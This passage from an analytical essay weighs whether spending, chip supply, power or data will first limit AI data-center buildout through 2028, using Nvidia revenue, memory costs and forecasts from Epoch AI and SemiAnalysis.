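If spending grows 30%, money will constrain scaling before a 36-gigawatt chip limit does only if a gigawatt costs more than about $46 billion. If spending grows 70%, that threshold rises to $79 billion. The cost per gigawatt therefore matters to a forecaster who expects moderate growth in spending, but one who expects fast growth can mostly ignore it.

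Nvidia's sales give a rough check on Patel's estimate of 20 to 30 gigawatts for 2026. Nvidia reported $107.6 billion of data center revenue for its third fiscal quarter, including about $20 billion from Rubin (Shilov, 2026, *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*). At $40 billion per gigawatt for Rubin and $25 billion for the rest, Nvidia sold about 4 gigawatts in three months, a rate of 16 a year. Google, Amazon and AMD could plausibly account for the remainder of Patel's estimate.

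Rising prices also make revenue growth a poor measure of new capacity. In November, Nvidia raised its revenue growth forecast for fiscal 2028, which covers most of 2027, from 70% to about 75% (Kerravala, 2026, *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang*). If all its sales moved from Blackwell to Rubin over that time, revenue per gigawatt would rise 60%, and 75% more revenue would mean only 9% more gigawatts. The real increase in gigawatts should be larger, since Nvidia already sells Rubin and will probably keep selling some Blackwell. The higher price also buys much more computation per gigawatt.

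### Memory prices

The cost of memory has changed faster than other costs. Tom's Hardware reports Morgan Stanley's estimate that a Rubin rack costs $7.8 million, including about $2 million for memory, which is 435% more than in the previous generation. Memory costs more partly because the new rack holds 54 terabytes of one type of working memory, three times as much as a GB200 rack.

At $2 million of memory per rack, Foxconn's number of racks implies about $7 billion of memory per gigawatt. Patel says memory makes up 30% of the large technology companies' capital expenditure in 2026, which would be $15 billion of the $50 billion cost of a gigawatt. His figure appears to include Nvidia's markup on the memory it buys, which would explain some of the difference between the two estimates. If memory prices doubled, a gigawatt would cost $57 billion by the lower estimate and $65 billion by the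 higher one, so the same spending would buy 12 to 23% less capacity.

Nvidia's customers will pay for most of the increase in memory prices, but Nvidia will absorb some of it. Kress said in August that memory prices would rise further into 2027, and that Nvidia's gross margin would fall from 75% to 71 or 72% before its own price increases took effect.

A memory shortage can therefore look like a shortage of money. Suppose buyers could pay for 58 gigawatts at $50 billion each, but chipmakers can supply only 36. Buyers would bid against each other, and the price could rise to $79 billion per gigawatt before their money ran out. At that price, money and chips would both seem to limit buyers to 36 gigawatts. But chips would still be the binding constraint, because another $100 billion of spending would only raise the price further, while another gigawatt of chips would go straight into use.

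### How revenue moves the other limits

Some combinations in the first table are much less likely than others, because AI revenue affects all three limits. Epoch AI estimates that owning and running a one-gigawatt GB200 data center costs $8.5 billion a year, including the cost of capital. Scaling that estimate from a construction cost of $38 billion to $50 billion gives about $11 billion a year. At that rate, owners who added 58 gigawatts in 2028 would need roughly $640 billion a year to cover the cost, six times what OpenAI and Anthropic now earn together. The two labs would earn that much in two years if their revenue tripled annually, but not if it only doubled. Cloud customers and advertising could pay for part of the cost.

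If revenue grows that fast, expensive electricity won't stop companies from building. Epoch AI's assumptions about power use and prices imply an electricity bill of about $590 million a year per gigawatt, or 7% of the total cost. An on-site plant adds roughly $5 billion to the cost of a gigawatt. With fast on-site growth, a little over half of the world's new capacity would have one, so the average gigawatt would cost about $53 billion. The money limit would drop from 58 gigawatts to 55, while the power limit would rise from 20 to 54. Companies with high revenue would readily accept that trade, and chips would then become the limit unless AI also gets more than about 44% of EUV output.

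Money can't speed up every permit or pipeline, so on-site power generation could still grow slowly even if spending is fast. Power most clearly limits AI scaling in that case.

If revenue disappoints, AI companies may never need enough power to cause a shortage. With flat spending, the industry would build only 20 gigawatts in 2028, which could be powered even in the slow case. Developers would cancel generator orders, and buyers who still needed generators would get them sooner. AI would also be unlikely to take half of the world's EUV output, since AI companies would no longer be outbidding phone makers. Forecasters who had expected a power shortage wouldn't see one, but they couldn't conclude that power had been plentiful all along.

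Nvidia's finances link the limits on money and chips. Kress said that the frontier labs are growing faster than their balance sheets and credit can support. Nvidia has invested nearly $50 billion in them and arranged partnerships with six financial firms to raise over $500 billion more, enough for about 10 gigawatts. It has also secured land and power for 4.25 gigawatts at a SoftBank Energy campus that OpenAI will use. Labs that need Nvidia's financial support should account for about a quarter of its sales in fiscal 2028. Nvidia can therefore relieve shortages of both money and power while its sales are booming, but if sales fell, it would have less cash to lend when the labs needed it most.

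### Where data comes in

A shortage of data reduces capacity only if labs decide to spend less on training, so data doesn't belong in the same calculation.

Suppose a third of planned spending in 2028 is for training, and a data shortage leads labs to cut that part in half, so total spending falls by a sixth. With 70% growth, the money limit drops from 58 gigawatts to 48, which is still above a chip limit of 36, so the industry builds just as much and uses more of it for inference. With 30% growth, the money limit drops from 34 gigawatts to 28, so the industry builds less. Forecasters who think data will run out first may therefore be right about training even if data centers keep filling up.

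### What the calculation leaves out

Buyers can often replace a scarce input with a less scarce one. If every company ran its chips at reduced power, as Meta planned to, 36 gigawatts of chips would need about 31 gigawatts of power and would train models only about 4% more slowly. A small power shortage would therefore reduce computation only slightly. When chips are short, owners can keep old ones running for longer.

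Stocks of uninstalled chips make it harder to tell which limit applies in a given year. Chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, but Epoch AI estimates that only 16 million were working if installation took one quarter, or 12 million if it took two. Installing chips faster gives companies a one-time gain. Hyperscalers brought Rubin into production in about a month, half the time the previous generation needed, according to Kerravala. At 36 gigawatts a year, saving one month puts an extra 3 gigawatts to work.

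Each year's spending also doesn't all pay for that year's construction, because companies pay deposits years ahead. If a fifth of each year's spending went to the following year's capacity, the money limit for 2028 would be 53 gigawatts instead of 58 if spending grows 70% a year, and 32 instead of 34 if it grows 30%. The faster spending grows, the more the simple calculation overstates that year's capacity.

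World totals also hide differences between companies. Patel says CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, has over 98% of its compute in contracts longer than three years. A lab that signed early still pays the old price for its chips, while a latecomer with just as much money finds little to rent. In the same year, one lab could be short of chips, another of credit and a third of finished buildings.

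### Assumptions behind each forecast

| Forecast | Assumptions that lead to it | First limit in 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| SemiAnalysis | 70% spending growth, fast on-site growth, AI gets 30 to 40% of EUV output | Chips, at 36 to 49 gigawatts |
| Epoch AI, August 2024 | US data center capacity grows only 15% a year | Power, at about 13 gigawatts |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Two labs keep quadrupling their compute | The industry's total output |
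| CSIS and Musk | Spending keeps growing, slow on-site growth | Power, at 20 gigawatts |
| Financial skeptics | Spending growth of 30% or less, fast on-site growth | Money, at 20 to 34 gigawatts |

SemiAnalysis's published numbers are fairly consistent with each other. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues expect new US data centers to need 21 gigawatts of power in 2026 and 84 in 2030. At a constant growth rate, that means 42 gigawatts in 2028, enough for about 32 gigawatts of servers. New servers worldwide would total 46 gigawatts and take 38% of EUV output. On-site plants would have to supply about three-quarters of the new US capacity, in line with the forecast of "well over half". The weak point is speed, because on-site plants support 3 gigawatts of servers today and would have to support about 25 more in 2028 alone.

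Nvidia's forecast supports SemiAnalysis's ranking for 2027. Kress said customers' plans would have let Nvidia double its growth, but a supply shortage would hold it to about 70%. She expected the shortage to last until at least the end of fiscal 2028. Nvidia benefits when customers think its chips are scarce, but it was also telling investors to expect less revenue than customers wanted to spend.

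Epoch AI's 2024 conclusion that power would be the first limit needs only one assumption, that US data center capacity grows 15% a year. At that rate, the United States would add about 9 gigawatts of data centers of all kinds in 2028, and power would be the first limit even if AI spending stayed flat. US construction is already well above that pace, so anyone who still expects power to be the first limit needs a different reason, such as permits or gas pipelines.

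Epoch AI's later argument depends on which labs get the capacity. Patel expects OpenAI and Anthropic to have about 10 gigawatts each at the end of 2027. To quadruple their compute in 2028 with chips that are 1.4 times as efficient, they would need to go from a combined 20 gigawatts to 57. That extra 37 gigawatts is slightly more than the whole industry could add if AI kept its 30% share of EUV output. They could still rent older capacity from others, but they couldn't quadruple their compute again in 2029.

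The skeptics' argument requires spending growth to slow well below its recent rate. At 30% growth, money and chips limit capacity at almost the same level, but Burry's view of depreciation would make money clearly the tighter limit of the two. In Epoch AI's cost model, shortening the life of the IT equipment to three years raises the yearly cost of a gigawatt from $8.5 billion to about $13 billion. The same revenue would then support 22 gigawatts instead of 34. If on-site power grows slowly, though, power would still be a slightly tighter limit than money.
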